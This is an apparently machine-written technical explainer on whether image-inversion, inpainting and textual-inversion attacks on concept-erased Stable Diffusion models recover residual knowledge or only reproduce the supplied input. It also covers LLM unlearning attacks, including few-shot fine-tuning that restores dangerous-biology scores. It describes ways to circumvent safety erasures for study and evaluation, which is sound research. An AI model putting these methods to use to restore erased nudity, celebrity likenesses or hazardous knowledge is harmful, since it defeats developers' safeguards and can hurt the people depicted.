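# Recovered Knowledge or Reproduced Input: Judging Image and Latent Attacks on Concept-Erased Image Generators

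## Erased image generators and attacks that supply images or starting noise

Concept erasure techniques are meant to stop a trained image generator from producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a living painter's style, a type of object or a celebrity's face. The developer edits the generator's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and tries to leave everything else it can draw intact. The generator is called the original model before the edit and the erased model afterwards.

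Prompting an erased model with the concept's name usually produces some other picture, but that doesn't prove the erasure worked, because it tests only the name. Researchers therefore attack erased models, often by searching for odd wording that brings the concept back. Other attacks supply a picture of the concept instead of words, or starting noise computed from such a picture, and the concept often appears in the output. This counts against the erasure only if it comes from residual knowledge, meaning information about the concept that the erased model's weights still hold. The output may instead be a reproduction, which shows the concept because the input already contained it.

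### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly released latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this type of image generator to save computation. An encoder compresses a picture into a latent, a much smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the latent measures 4 × 64 × 64, according to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), so 16,384 numbers represent the 786,432 pixel values of a 512 × 512 colour image.

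Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder first, separately from the rest of the system. The two remove detail too fine to notice and learn little about the content of pictures. Encoding and then decoding almost any picture returns roughly the same picture, regardless of what the rest of the system has learned about the subject.

Knowledge of what things look like sits mainly in a second component, the denoising network. To train it, the developer takes the latent $z_0$ of a training picture and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

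$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 at step 0, where the latent is clean, to nearly 0 at the last step $T$, where the latent is almost all noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it.

Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the routine that drives the process, first draws a random array of pure noise, called the starting noise $z_T$. The network predicts the noise in this array, the sampler removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, commonly 50 times, until a clean latent is left for the decoder. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way. DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), the most important sampler here, can run without adding any, in which case the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture.

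A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Inside the denoising network, cross-attention layers connect the embeddings to the picture. Each position in the latent produces a query, which the layer compares with a key computed from each word. The position then takes in a mixture of the words' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compute the keys and values, and several erasure methods edit these matrices.

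A prompt alone steers rather weakly, so the sampler exaggerates its effect. At each step it runs the network twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without, and combines the two predictions, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, set out:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]$$

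Here $\theta$ is the weights and $w$, a number above 1, is the guidance strength. In practice, "without a prompt" means with an empty prompt. If the user's prompt is also empty, the bracketed term is zero and the guidance has no effect. The network then generates a picture from the latent alone, which is convenient for an attacker who wants to keep the concept's name out of the process.

### What erasure does to the weights

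Developers can also suppress a concept by filtering the training data and retraining the model. Gandikota and colleagues report that this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and that the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Developers can filter the output instead, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off. Editing the weights takes far less compute than retraining, and the edit is distributed with the model.

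Their own method, ESD (erased stable diffusion), is a good example of how an edit works. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and fine-tunes a second copy until its prediction under the concept's name $c$ matches this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

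This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets the strength. A prompt for Van Gogh now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh. The method needs no training images because the original model's knowledge of the concept provides the direction to avoid.

The target specifies what the model should predict when given the concept's name, but not what it should predict when the prompt is empty and the latent already looks like a Van Gogh. The result in that case depends on which weights the developer tunes. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure mostly takes effect when the name is in the prompt. ESD-u tunes the other layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, where the erasure should hold even if the concept isn't in the prompt.

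There are many more methods (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, test twelve), but besides ESD these four come up most in work on image and latent attacks:

- UCE (unified concept editing) computes new versions of $W_K$ and $W_V$ in one calculation, without gradual retraining. As *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives them, the new matrices send the erased concept's embeddings to substitute outputs and keep the outputs for a list of preserved concepts close to their old values. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline, because it fits any architecture with this kind of cross-attention.
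- AdvUnlearn searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the edit in the text encoder instead of the denoising network. The erasing objective itself comes from ESD, as *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) explains.
- STEREO, from Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, alternates between erasing the concept and hunting for text embeddings that revive it. It then goes back to the original model and erases once, steering away from everything the hunt turned up.
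- Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign of the loss flipped, so that the network gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, run it on 500 pictures per concept for at most 60 steps, since longer runs damage the whole model. (Their appendix gives the aim as raising the concept's likelihood. This looks like a slip, as the main text has it the other way round.)

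Which part of the model was edited matters a good deal for attacks that supply images. ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn all leave the image encoder and decoder unchanged, so a picture of the erased concept passes through them as well as before. AdvUnlearn also leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network keeps whatever it had learned about churches, and an evaluator hardly needs an attack to show this. With an empty prompt, the only difference from the original model is that the edited text encoder may represent that prompt slightly differently.

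It is still unclear how much of the concept survives the other methods. Lu and colleagues propose two ways an edit might work. It might redirect the guidance and leave the knowledge in place, or it might make the concept itself unlikely, so that the model generates a neighbouring concept instead. Xiang and colleagues argue that most existing methods do little more than cut the link between words and images. If they are right, a defence can block every text prompt and still leave the visual knowledge intact, which is why researchers are interested in attacks that bypass the text.

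### Inversion

Inversion computes a starting noise from which the model will regenerate a given image. The evaluator encodes the image as a latent $z_0$, then runs the sampler backwards, adding at each step the noise that the network would have removed, until the latent reaches the noise level at which generation starts.

A DDIM step is deterministic, so in principle it can be undone exactly. The catch is that undoing it requires the network's prediction at $z_t$, and $z_t$ is the unknown. Standard DDIM inversion gets around this by using the prediction from the latent it already has:

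$$z_t \approx C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},\,t-1,\,c)$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed numbers that depend only on the noise schedule. The first term is a rescaled copy of the latent from the previous step, and the network's weights appear only in the second term.

Each step introduces a small error, and over 50 steps the errors add up. To reduce them, Rusanovsky and colleagues use an inversion method called Renoise, which refines the estimate several times at every step. Xiang and colleagues instead run 25 rounds of gradient descent on each $z_t$ to bring it close to satisfying the exact relation. Rusanovsky's group gives the model a caption of the image during inversion, while Xiang's group keeps the prompt empty, reasoning that the erasure tampered with the text route. Both groups compute the starting noise with the erased model's own network.

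Ordinary starting noise consists of 16,384 entries that a random number generator produces independently of any image. Inverted starting noise has the same number of entries, but every one depends on the supplied image.

### Four ways to give the model a picture

Inverted noise is one of four routes by which visual content gets into an erased model. The most obvious route is a reference image supplied alongside the prompt. *AnyEdit* (2024), a paper on instruction-based image editing, describes adding a new cross-attention layer next to each existing one in a Stable Diffusion model. The new layers take their keys and values from features of the supplied image, and the network adds their output to that of the text layers. The starting noise can stay random because every denoising step receives information about the image. An evaluator who adds such layers to an erased model also adds weights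 that the erasure never changed.

Attacks can also use inpainting, in which the model fills in the masked part of an image. *DeltaDeno* (2025), a paper on generating images of anomalies, describes a method for such edits in which the sampler uses a mask to blend two latents at each step, keeping the network's proposal inside the masked area and the source image's latent outside it. Lu and colleagues mask a 225 × 225 square in the middle of a 512 × 512 image of the erased concept, which leaves about 81% of the image visible to the model.

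The same group also has the original model generate the concept for 5 or 10 of its 50 steps, then passes the partly denoised latent to the erased model to complete. The erased model doesn't receive a finished image, but the original model, which can still generate the concept, has already had several steps to move the latent towards it.

To use inverted starting noise, the evaluator replaces the random starting array with the computed one. The erased model then runs through all of its steps, so the procedure looks like an ordinary generation from an unusual seed. It requires full access to the weights and a picture of the concept. This makes it a bit peculiar as an attack, because someone who already has the forbidden picture gains little by getting it back. Its value, if it has any, is in diagnosing what the weights still hold. Rusanovsky and colleagues say that they aren't proposing an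 attack.

### Attack success rate

The usual score for all this is the attack success rate, the share of outputs in which a classifier detects the erased concept. Xiang and colleagues use a different classifier for each kind of concept:

| Erased concept | Classifier | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | NudeNet, a nudity detector | It detects nudity in the output |
| Artistic style | A vision transformer with 129 classes, fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection of paintings | It recognises the erased style |
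| Object | ResNet-50, an image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet photo collection | It recognises the erased object |
| Identity | The GIPHY Celebrity Detector | It finds a face and ranks the erased celebrity first |

Lu and colleagues report much the same quantity for objects and call it classification accuracy. For artistic styles, according to their appendix, they instead use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.

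The rate is less precise than its decimals suggest. With 50 target images, as in the celebrity tests, a single image changes it by two percentage points. The natural ceiling is also not always 100%, since the original model reaches only 78% in one of Lu's comparisons. More images or a better classifier would help with these ordinary measurement problems, but would not solve the problem that the classifier receives only the finished image.

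Taylor Swift is one of the three celebrities in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. They generated candidate pictures of her with the original model and used the GIPHY detector to select 50 as targets. Given an ordinary prompt, their erased models produced a weakened likeness or a different face. They then encoded one of the 50 pictures, used the erased model to compute starting noise from it, and had the same model generate an image from that noise with an empty prompt. In most cases her picture came back and the detector ranked Taylor Swift first, which raised the attack success rate.

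The attack's success rate would rise whether the face came from the model's weights or from the supplied noise. The detector had accepted the supplied picture before the test began, so a good enough copy of it was always likely to pass. The same group also got recognisable pictures of the same woman from a network with random weights, which had never learned anyone's face.

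## What separates recovered knowledge from reproduced input

When an erased model outputs a face, evaluators have to work out where it came from, and researchers who study language models have the same problem with text. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examine attacks on models whose developers tried to make them unlearn something, which is the text counterpart of erasure. They identify two possible sources for the text an attack brings out. The model may have failed to forget it, or the evaluation itself may have put it in. For image generators, a third possible source is the other, unerased networks that attacks often involve.

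### Three places the concept can come from

Residual knowledge is stored in the weights of the concept-erased model. For example, a denoising network trained on photographs of churches may still turn a vague grey shape into a steeple after erasure.

The supplied material may be a picture, starting noise computed from one, or the visible part of a masked picture. It may also be an invented word. In textual inversion, the attacker adds a new word to the vocabulary and adjusts its embedding $e$ until the frozen model is good at denoising a few reference pictures whenever the word is in the prompt $c$:

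$$e^* = \arg\min_e\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, [c, e])\|_2^2\,\right]$$

*M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, describes this kind of technique as a way for users to inject concepts from a few images. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used it to test seven erasure methods and concluded that the concepts had survived. Whether the same optimisation counts as adding a concept or recovering one therefore depends on whether a hobbyist runs it on an ordinary model or an evaluator runs it on an erased one.

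Helper networks are the other networks used in the attack. Examples include the encoder and adapter (added cross-attention layers) that process a reference picture, a classifier that steers a search towards pictures it recognises, and the original model when it runs the first few denoising steps. Any of these may have learned the concept in training.

In an example with text, Feng and colleagues trained a small language model on a biology test until it overfitted to the questions, then used that model to search for a string of tokens to put in front of each question. The string raised the score of the ordinary version of the model, which had not trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can give a model new knowledge. The string may also have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Their other tests suggest that the format matters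 a lot, since one attack scored 53.9% when the model only had to pick a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Either way, the string came from a search on a different network from the one tested.

What counts as part of the model is partly a matter of definition. A developer who releases a generator releases the text encoder, the denoising network and the decoder together, so if the denoising network, which AdvUnlearn leaves unchanged, can still generate churches, that ability is residual knowledge. An adapter that the attacker added is not part of the erased model. An image can also draw on both sources, when the material the attacker supplies narrows the range of possible images and the model's weights provide the remaining detail.

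### The counterfactual criterion

Under the counterfactual criterion, the evaluator repeats the attack on a model that lacks the concept. If the attack fails there and succeeds on the erased model, the difference presumably comes from the erased model's weights. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, quote a definition of this kind from earlier work on text:

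$$\mathrm{mem}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{D \ni y}\,[S(A(D), y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D' \not\ni y}\,[S(A(D'), y)]$$

$A(D)$ is a model trained on the data $D$, and $S$ is its performance on a passage $y$. The definition takes the average performance of models trained on the passage and subtracts the average performance of models that were not. For erasure, the concept replaces the passage and the attack success rate replaces $S$. Schwarzschild and colleagues reject the definition for legal use because it requires retraining many models, which is just as much of a problem for image generators.

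A fair comparison repeats the whole attack on the control model, including the inversion. When an evaluator inverts a picture with the erased model's network, the resulting starting noise is fitted to that network. Another model may well produce a garbled image from the same noise for reasons unrelated to the concept.

If the attack also succeeds on the control, it can work without residual knowledge, so its success on the erased model is no longer evidence that the erasure failed. The control result doesn't show that the erasure worked either, because the erased model may still retain everything it learned about churches and the attack may not have needed it.

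A failure on the control can also mislead, because the control may just be a worse generator that draws everything badly, including churches. A useful control has to lack the concept but draw other things competently, and such a model is hard to produce.

Results also tend to be a matter of degree. Pham and colleagues tested whether textual inversion can produce concepts that a model never learned, using concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data and two small models of handwritten digits, one of which was trained without one of the digits. Textual inversion worked significantly worse in both cases, but that does not mean that it failed completely. The recovery rates they report for erased models do not subtract any success it had on unlearned concepts.

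### The budget criterion

If the input is too small to specify the concept, the rest must have come from elsewhere. This is the attraction of the budget criterion, which needs no second model, at least at first sight. For Stable Diffusion v1.4 the sizes are easy to work out:

| Input | Size | Most it could hold, at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers | 262,144 bits |
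| Embeddings of a whole prompt | 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers | 946,176 bits |
| One learned word embedding | 768 numbers | 12,288 bits |
| Prompt of five tokens | 5 choices from a vocabulary of 49,408 | about 78 bits |

The starting noise has as many numbers as the encoded image, so it has room for the whole picture. A learned word has less than 5% as many. Each prompt token is one of 49,408 choices, so it carries at most $\log_2 49{,}408 \approx 15.6$ bits, and five tokens carry at most 78. Those 78 bits are enough to pick one prompt out of about $3 \times 10^{23}$, but far too few to store a face.

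These figures are upper limits. Write $X$ for the input, $C$ for the concept, $d$ for the number of entries and $b$ for the bits in each. Then

$$I(X; C) \;\le\; H(X) \;\le\; b\,d$$

The evaluator wants to know the quantity on the left, the information the input carries about the concept. The middle term is all the information in the input. Only the term on the right can be calculated from the dimensions, and only if the precision is also known, since a single number with unlimited decimals could encode a whole photograph. Random starting noise has the same $d$ as inverted noise but carries no information about churches. A large capacity therefore doesn't show whether the input supplied the concept, though a small one can rule out the input as the only source.

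Feng and colleagues encounter this gap between an input's capacity and its actual content. They examine an earlier attack in which a string of 100 tokens brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on a biology test of just under 1,300 four-option questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, the string can hold roughly 1,500 bits. They estimate that the correct answers take about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained them. Their estimate favors the attack, because it counts two bits for each correct answer even though guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. By the standard rate-distortion formula, reaching 55% takes about 0.29 bits per question, or under 400 bits in total.

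The string had plenty of room for the answers, but the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to the other 1,290 would have got into it. They could have come from the original model, because the search also rewarded strings that kept the unlearned model's internal activations close to the original's. Counting bits alone can't show whether the string supplied the answers.

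Searching for a good input can itself add information. An attacker who tries 1,024 random seeds and keeps the best one adds up to 10 bits, which is little compared with the information in a learned word but quite a lot compared with that in a five-token prompt.

Evidence is mixed on how much the middle rows of the table can hold in practice. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) concludes that a single word embedding can represent several images, with different trigger words calling up different ones. This doesn't show that the embedding's 768 numbers contained the images, since they may only have had to point to things the generator could already draw. Pham and colleagues' learned words brought back churches in 87.4% of images from a model erased with ESD, but in none from a model erased with Forget-Me-Not. This suggests that the words didn't contain the churches,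 since a word that could hold a church by itself should have worked on both models. However, Forget-Me-Not edits the cross-attention layers, so it may have damaged the route through which a word affects the image.

*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct test for the embeddings of a whole prompt. The researchers searched for embeddings that make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce individual training images it has memorised. As a check, they ran the same search for 1,000 steps on 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorised. The search could adjust 59,136 numbers, which was enough to force the model to reproduce every photograph almost perfectly.

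Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for a limit that would let the test distinguish memorised images from ordinary photographs again. Restricting the size of the embeddings to the range of real prompts did not help much. Ordinary photographs then took 2,000 steps instead of about 500, and 10,000 under the tightest restriction, but they could still be reproduced. Limiting the number of steps worked better. Memorised images needed about 10 steps, so the researchers stop at 50, when hardly any ordinary photographs have been reproduced.

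Limiting the number of steps restricts how much the search can write into the input, but the limit might be too strict for concepts. The search took about 200 steps to find pictures that the model had generated from ordinary captions, and could therefore draw, so a 50-step limit would have missed them.

#### Adversarial compression

Schwarzschild and colleagues turn the budget idea into a measurement for text. Their adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a passage $y$ by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model $M$ recite it word for word, both in tokens:

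$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x |x| \;\text{ such that }\; M(x) = y$$

A training passage counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1, meaning that a prompt too short to contain the passage can elicit it. Looser definitions, which lack this condition on length, count a text as memorised if any prompt elicits it, even one that contains the text and an instruction to repeat it. In one case, an automated search found two tokens that made a chat model recite a specific 16-word quotation when they were added to a request for a famous quote.

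The sanity checks are good. For random strings of tokens, and for news sentences published after the models' training, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target. One small open model had memorised nearly half of a set of famous quotations. The ratio also revealed shallow unlearning. After 16 steps of gradient ascent, a model could no longer complete any of the answers it was supposed to forget, but a considerable share of them remained compressible.

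For inverted starting noise, the ratio is 16,384 divided by 16,384, or exactly 1, so a returned picture would not count as recovered knowledge. For a learned word, the ratio is about 21, which looks like much stronger evidence of recovered knowledge.

The comparison has limits, however. With text, input and output are both measured in tokens, and the match is exact. An image generator makes up whatever the prompt leaves open, so it produces a whole picture from any five-token prompt, and almost every output is longer than its input. The ratio is meaningful only if the output has to match a particular target, and a concept has no such target. Any picture of a church counts as a church, and producing one takes far fewer bits than reproducing a given photograph.

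Even in text, a short prompt doesn't guarantee that the output was memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which has an enormous ratio of output to prompt length but recovers nothing memorised. They also suggest that the threshold for this ratio need not be 1 and could instead come from a general compression program, or from a language model known not to have trained on the passage. For images, the equivalent would be to take a competent generator that never learned the concept and measure the smallest input from which it can produce that concept. The evaluator would then need a control model again, which the budget criterion was supposed to avoid.

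For text evaluations, Feng and colleagues recommend injecting as little information as possible and disclosing a fixed budget for it, though they admit that their measures are rough. Disclosure would also be an easy improvement for image attacks, since papers often report an attack success rate without stating how many numbers the attacker could choose.

### The excess criterion

An evaluator can also check whether the output contains parts of the concept that were not in the input. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned a language model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the second group of facts, so they must have come from the model.

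For images, an evaluator might supply a singer's face from the front and check whether the model can produce her profile, or crop out a tattoo and check whether the model draws it. The new detail has to be true of the concept, not merely plausible, because any competent generator can complete half a face with another half that fits. The evaluator can check that half against the real person's face. But nearly any sensible completion of an image of a church or nudity is right, so it is difficult to tell knowledge of churches from knowledge of old stone buildings.

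The condition that nobody could guess the missing part is also harder to meet than it looks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, from a collection that appeared after the model's release. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. The questions presumably share patterns that help with guessing, and pictures in a set are likely to share such patterns too.

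Detail that is absent from the input may also come from a helper network. For example, if the original model carried out the first ten denoising steps, a correct tattoo in the output does not prove that the erased model retained any knowledge of it.

An output that contains nothing beyond the input is often uninformative, because a perfect inversion would add nothing even if the model retained full knowledge of the concept.

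### Knowledge that arrives with the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfectly removing a concept would not prevent a model from using it. They define knowledge as information available to the model, whether in its weights or in the user's prompt. Their example is a language model that has completely unlearned tigers. It retains the concepts of cats, stripes and large animals because it needs them for other topics, such as zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

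They call this ununlearning, whether a developer removed the knowledge or the model never had it. The best possible unlearning would yield a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data. Better unlearning can't solve the problem, because even that model would still accept the explanation. They conclude that developers will also have to filter content. They support their argument with worked examples and report no measurements.

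The logic carries over easily to images. If a model that never learned the concept would produce it from the same input, the output can't show that an erasure failed. The mechanism carries over less well, because Shumailov and colleagues have in mind language models that learn from their context. Stable Diffusion v1.4 does not reason from a definition to a picture, although a prompt for a big striped orange cat may get fairly close to a tiger. Supplying an image is cruder but in a way more powerful, because the model only has to pass the picture through, without combining anything. This is how a network with random weights could return a recognisable face in Xiang and colleagues' test.

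The tiger example also shows how the criteria depend on one another. Suppose a generator that was never trained on tigers draws a convincing one from a five-word description. The input carries few bits, and the picture has whiskers and paws that the description didn't mention, so the budget and excess criteria both suggest residual knowledge. Only a test on a control model would show that a generator with no knowledge of tigers can do the same. The budget and excess criteria take less work to apply, but without a control, an evaluator using them can mistake general competence for memory of the concept.

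### What counts as memory

Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid the question of origin by defining memory as the ability to generate an image or concept, whether that ability comes from training on the image or from generalisation. By their definition, an erased model has forgotten an image if it can no longer generate it "with a reasonable likelihood", and it has forgotten a concept if the same is true of every image of that concept. Effective erasure should then leave no starting noise that is both likely and able to produce a good image of the concept. They found such noise for every erasure method they tested.

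This view has some merit. A generator that draws a celebrity in a pose absent from its training data clearly retains information about her appearance. Anyone harmed by an output is also unlikely to care which array of numbers it came from.

But the definition admits more than generalisation. It also admits whatever the input brings along, and the only protection against this is the phrase about reasonable likelihood, which is weaker than it sounds. Starting noise normally comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, for which

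$$-\log p(z_T) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_T\|^2$$

The likelihood depends only on the array's norm, $\|z_T\|$, so shuffling the 16,384 entries would leave the likelihood unchanged but almost certainly ruin the picture. A "likely" array therefore has entries of normal overall size, but those entries can still encode a photograph in detail. The likelihood also doesn't measure how often a user would get such an array by chance.

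If such noise also exists for a model that never learned the concept, then that model has failed to forget too, and no erasure method could succeed. Rusanovsky and colleagues come close to accepting this when they suggest that full erasure may be intractable. They can define forgetting this way, but the definition was not designed to support their further conclusion that information about the erased concept persists in the model, which is a claim about its weights. Under the same definition, a model would also count as having failed to forget if it only reproduced a picture already encoded in the noise.

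For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the more practical question is what an attacker who already has the picture would gain. A copy of the picture is of little use, but the attacker can use a learned word in new prompts. Pham and colleagues report that erased models placed the learned concepts in new scenes about as well as the original model did. That could seriously harm the person in the pictures, even if her likeness came entirely from photographs the attacker supplied. The remedy would then be the filtering that Shumailov and colleagues call for, but it works only while the developer controls the system, and the attacker could still use another open model.

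Residual knowledge may matter to the developer even if it doesn't help today's attacks. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an unlearned language model scored 29.9% on questions about dangerous biology. After fine-tuning on just five examples from outside the material it was supposed to forget, it scored 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can hardly have taught it the subject. If an erased image generator retains knowledge in the same way, someone with the weights may be able to restore the concept with about as little fine-tuning, then generate it from ordinary prompts without a starting image.

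## Reconstructing a supplied image from its own starting noise

In two studies, researchers claim to find erased concepts in erased models using much the same experiment. They use the erased model to invert a picture of the concept into starting noise, then check whether the model can regenerate the picture from that noise, which it usually can. Neither study included the same test on a model that lacked the concept, so it is unclear how much of the output came from the supplied picture.

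### Reconstruction quality and relative distance

In a CVPR 2025 paper, Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for starting noise that can produce a good picture of the erased concept and is also likely to occur. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and the tench (a freshwater fish). Not every method covered every concept, so the tests included 42 erased models, all derived from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

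The comparison images were photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, that don't show the erased concept. The model received captions during inversion, and the caption for a church image presumably mentioned a church, so the erasure could interfere.

The first measure is how closely the regenerated picture matches the supplied one, as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{p_{\max}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

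Here $p_{\max}$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures. The researchers count 25 decibels (dB) or more as high quality. A typical pixel error is 5.6% of the full range at 25 dB and 2% at 34 dB.

The second measure is how ordinary the computed noise is. For each array they calculate the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), so a higher value means less likely noise. This gives one distribution of values for the concept pictures $E$, another for the reference photographs $R$ and a third for random noise $\mathcal{N}$. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another, and the relative distance is a ratio of two such distances:

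$$d_{\mathcal{N}}(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}$$

Good erasure should push the concept's noise far from normal without moving the noise for other pictures, which gives a high ratio. In the paper's example of a well-erased concept, the ratio is about 43. A ratio near 1 means that the concept's noise is no further from normal than the noise for other pictures.

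The published values only make sense if the distances are squared. In an illustration with a relative distance of 2.49, the concept's average NLL is 2,700 above that of random noise and the reference set's is 1,700 above, a ratio of about 1.6. The square of that ratio is close to 2.49. Squaring therefore makes the published values exaggerate the differences somewhat.

### What erasure changed

The highest relative distance in the main experiment was 2.49, for parachutes in a model erased with ESD. (The supplement gives 2.43 for the same model.) The supplement also gives results for the original model, which are the most useful numbers in the study:

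| Concept | PSNR in dB, erased models | PSNR in dB, original model | Relative distance, erased models | Relative distance, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.05–34.32 | 34.21 | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Parachute | 32.29–32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.40–31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93–29.01 | 28.97 | 1.05–1.94 | 1.98 |
| Church | 28.71–28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
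| Van Gogh | 27.17–27.60 | 27.61 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |

No erasure method changed the average PSNR by as much as half a decibel. The inversion settings matter far more. Raising the number of refinement rounds per step from 5 to 10 lowered the PSNR of one church picture from 26.3 dB to 16.9 dB. As Rusanovsky and colleagues point out, the differences between concepts come mostly from texture, because brushstrokes and bricks are harder to rebuild than skin or open sky.

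The relative distances are harder to interpret. Some fell below 1, which the researchers take as a sign that the erasure removed only the link to the text. But the original model scores 0.52 on tenches, so a low value there presumably reflects the tench pictures more than the erasure.

EraseDiff's value of 0.54 for nudity has a different cause. Compared with the original model, the distance rose more than fivefold for nudity and nearly fourteenfold for COCO photographs. The edit made nudity much less likely, but the ratio doesn't show this because the edit reduced the likelihood of other images even more.

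The record value for parachutes, the best erasure score in the main experiment, is misleading in the opposite direction. ESD brought the parachute noise closer to normal than it was in the original model (386,000 against 453,100 on the squared scale). The ratio went up only because the COCO noise moved closer to normal by a larger proportion.

### Why the original model is not enough of a comparison

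Erased models rebuild pictures of the concept about as well as the original model does. The natural explanation is that the erasure removed nothing, but it is also possible that rebuilding a picture doesn't require knowledge of what is in it. In that case, a model that had lost the concept completely would score the same.

Bayes' rule makes the gap easy to see. Let $K$ be the claim that the model kept the concept, and $S$ the observation that it scores like the original:

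$$\frac{P(K \mid S)}{P(\neg K \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid K)}{P(S \mid \neg K)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(\neg K)}$$

$P(S \mid K)$, the chance that a model with the concept would score this well, is close to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on $P(S \mid \neg K)$, the chance that a model without the concept would score just as well. If that is also close to 1, the experiment provides little evidence that the model still has the concept. We can't estimate $P(S \mid \neg K)$ by testing the original model, because it has both the concept and a general ability to reconstruct images.

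One of the nine methods, AdvUnlearn, leaves the denoising network unchanged, so its visual knowledge is certainly still there. It scores like the original model, as it should. There is no comparable case in which the knowledge is known to be gone.

The COCO photographs help a bit, because if an erased model had rebuilt them well and churches badly, that would have been decent evidence of real erasure. The experiment didn't find this. But a good reconstruction of a church is much less informative than a bad one would have been, since the erased model was never supposed to forget walls, windows and sky.

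Rusanovsky and colleagues also tested an image that no generator should have learned, a church picture cut into small patches and shuffled. They inverted it with a model from which churches had been erased, regenerated it and put the patches back in order. A classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, while the CLIP similarity to the word fell by only 10%. The researchers conclude that the model keeps certain associations with churches.

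The test does not seem to support this, because the patches came from a picture of a church and the researchers themselves put them back in the right places. If anything, it suggests that the network can preserve some of the content of almost any picture.

Reconstruction does not work equally well for every picture, however. The shuffled picture was reconstructed at only 15 dB, and its noise was less likely than that of the intact church, so the network's training does affect reconstruction. But the test compares a natural picture with an unnatural one. A photograph of an unfamiliar kind of building would still be natural, and might well be reconstructed at 28 dB.

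### Many starting noises for one picture

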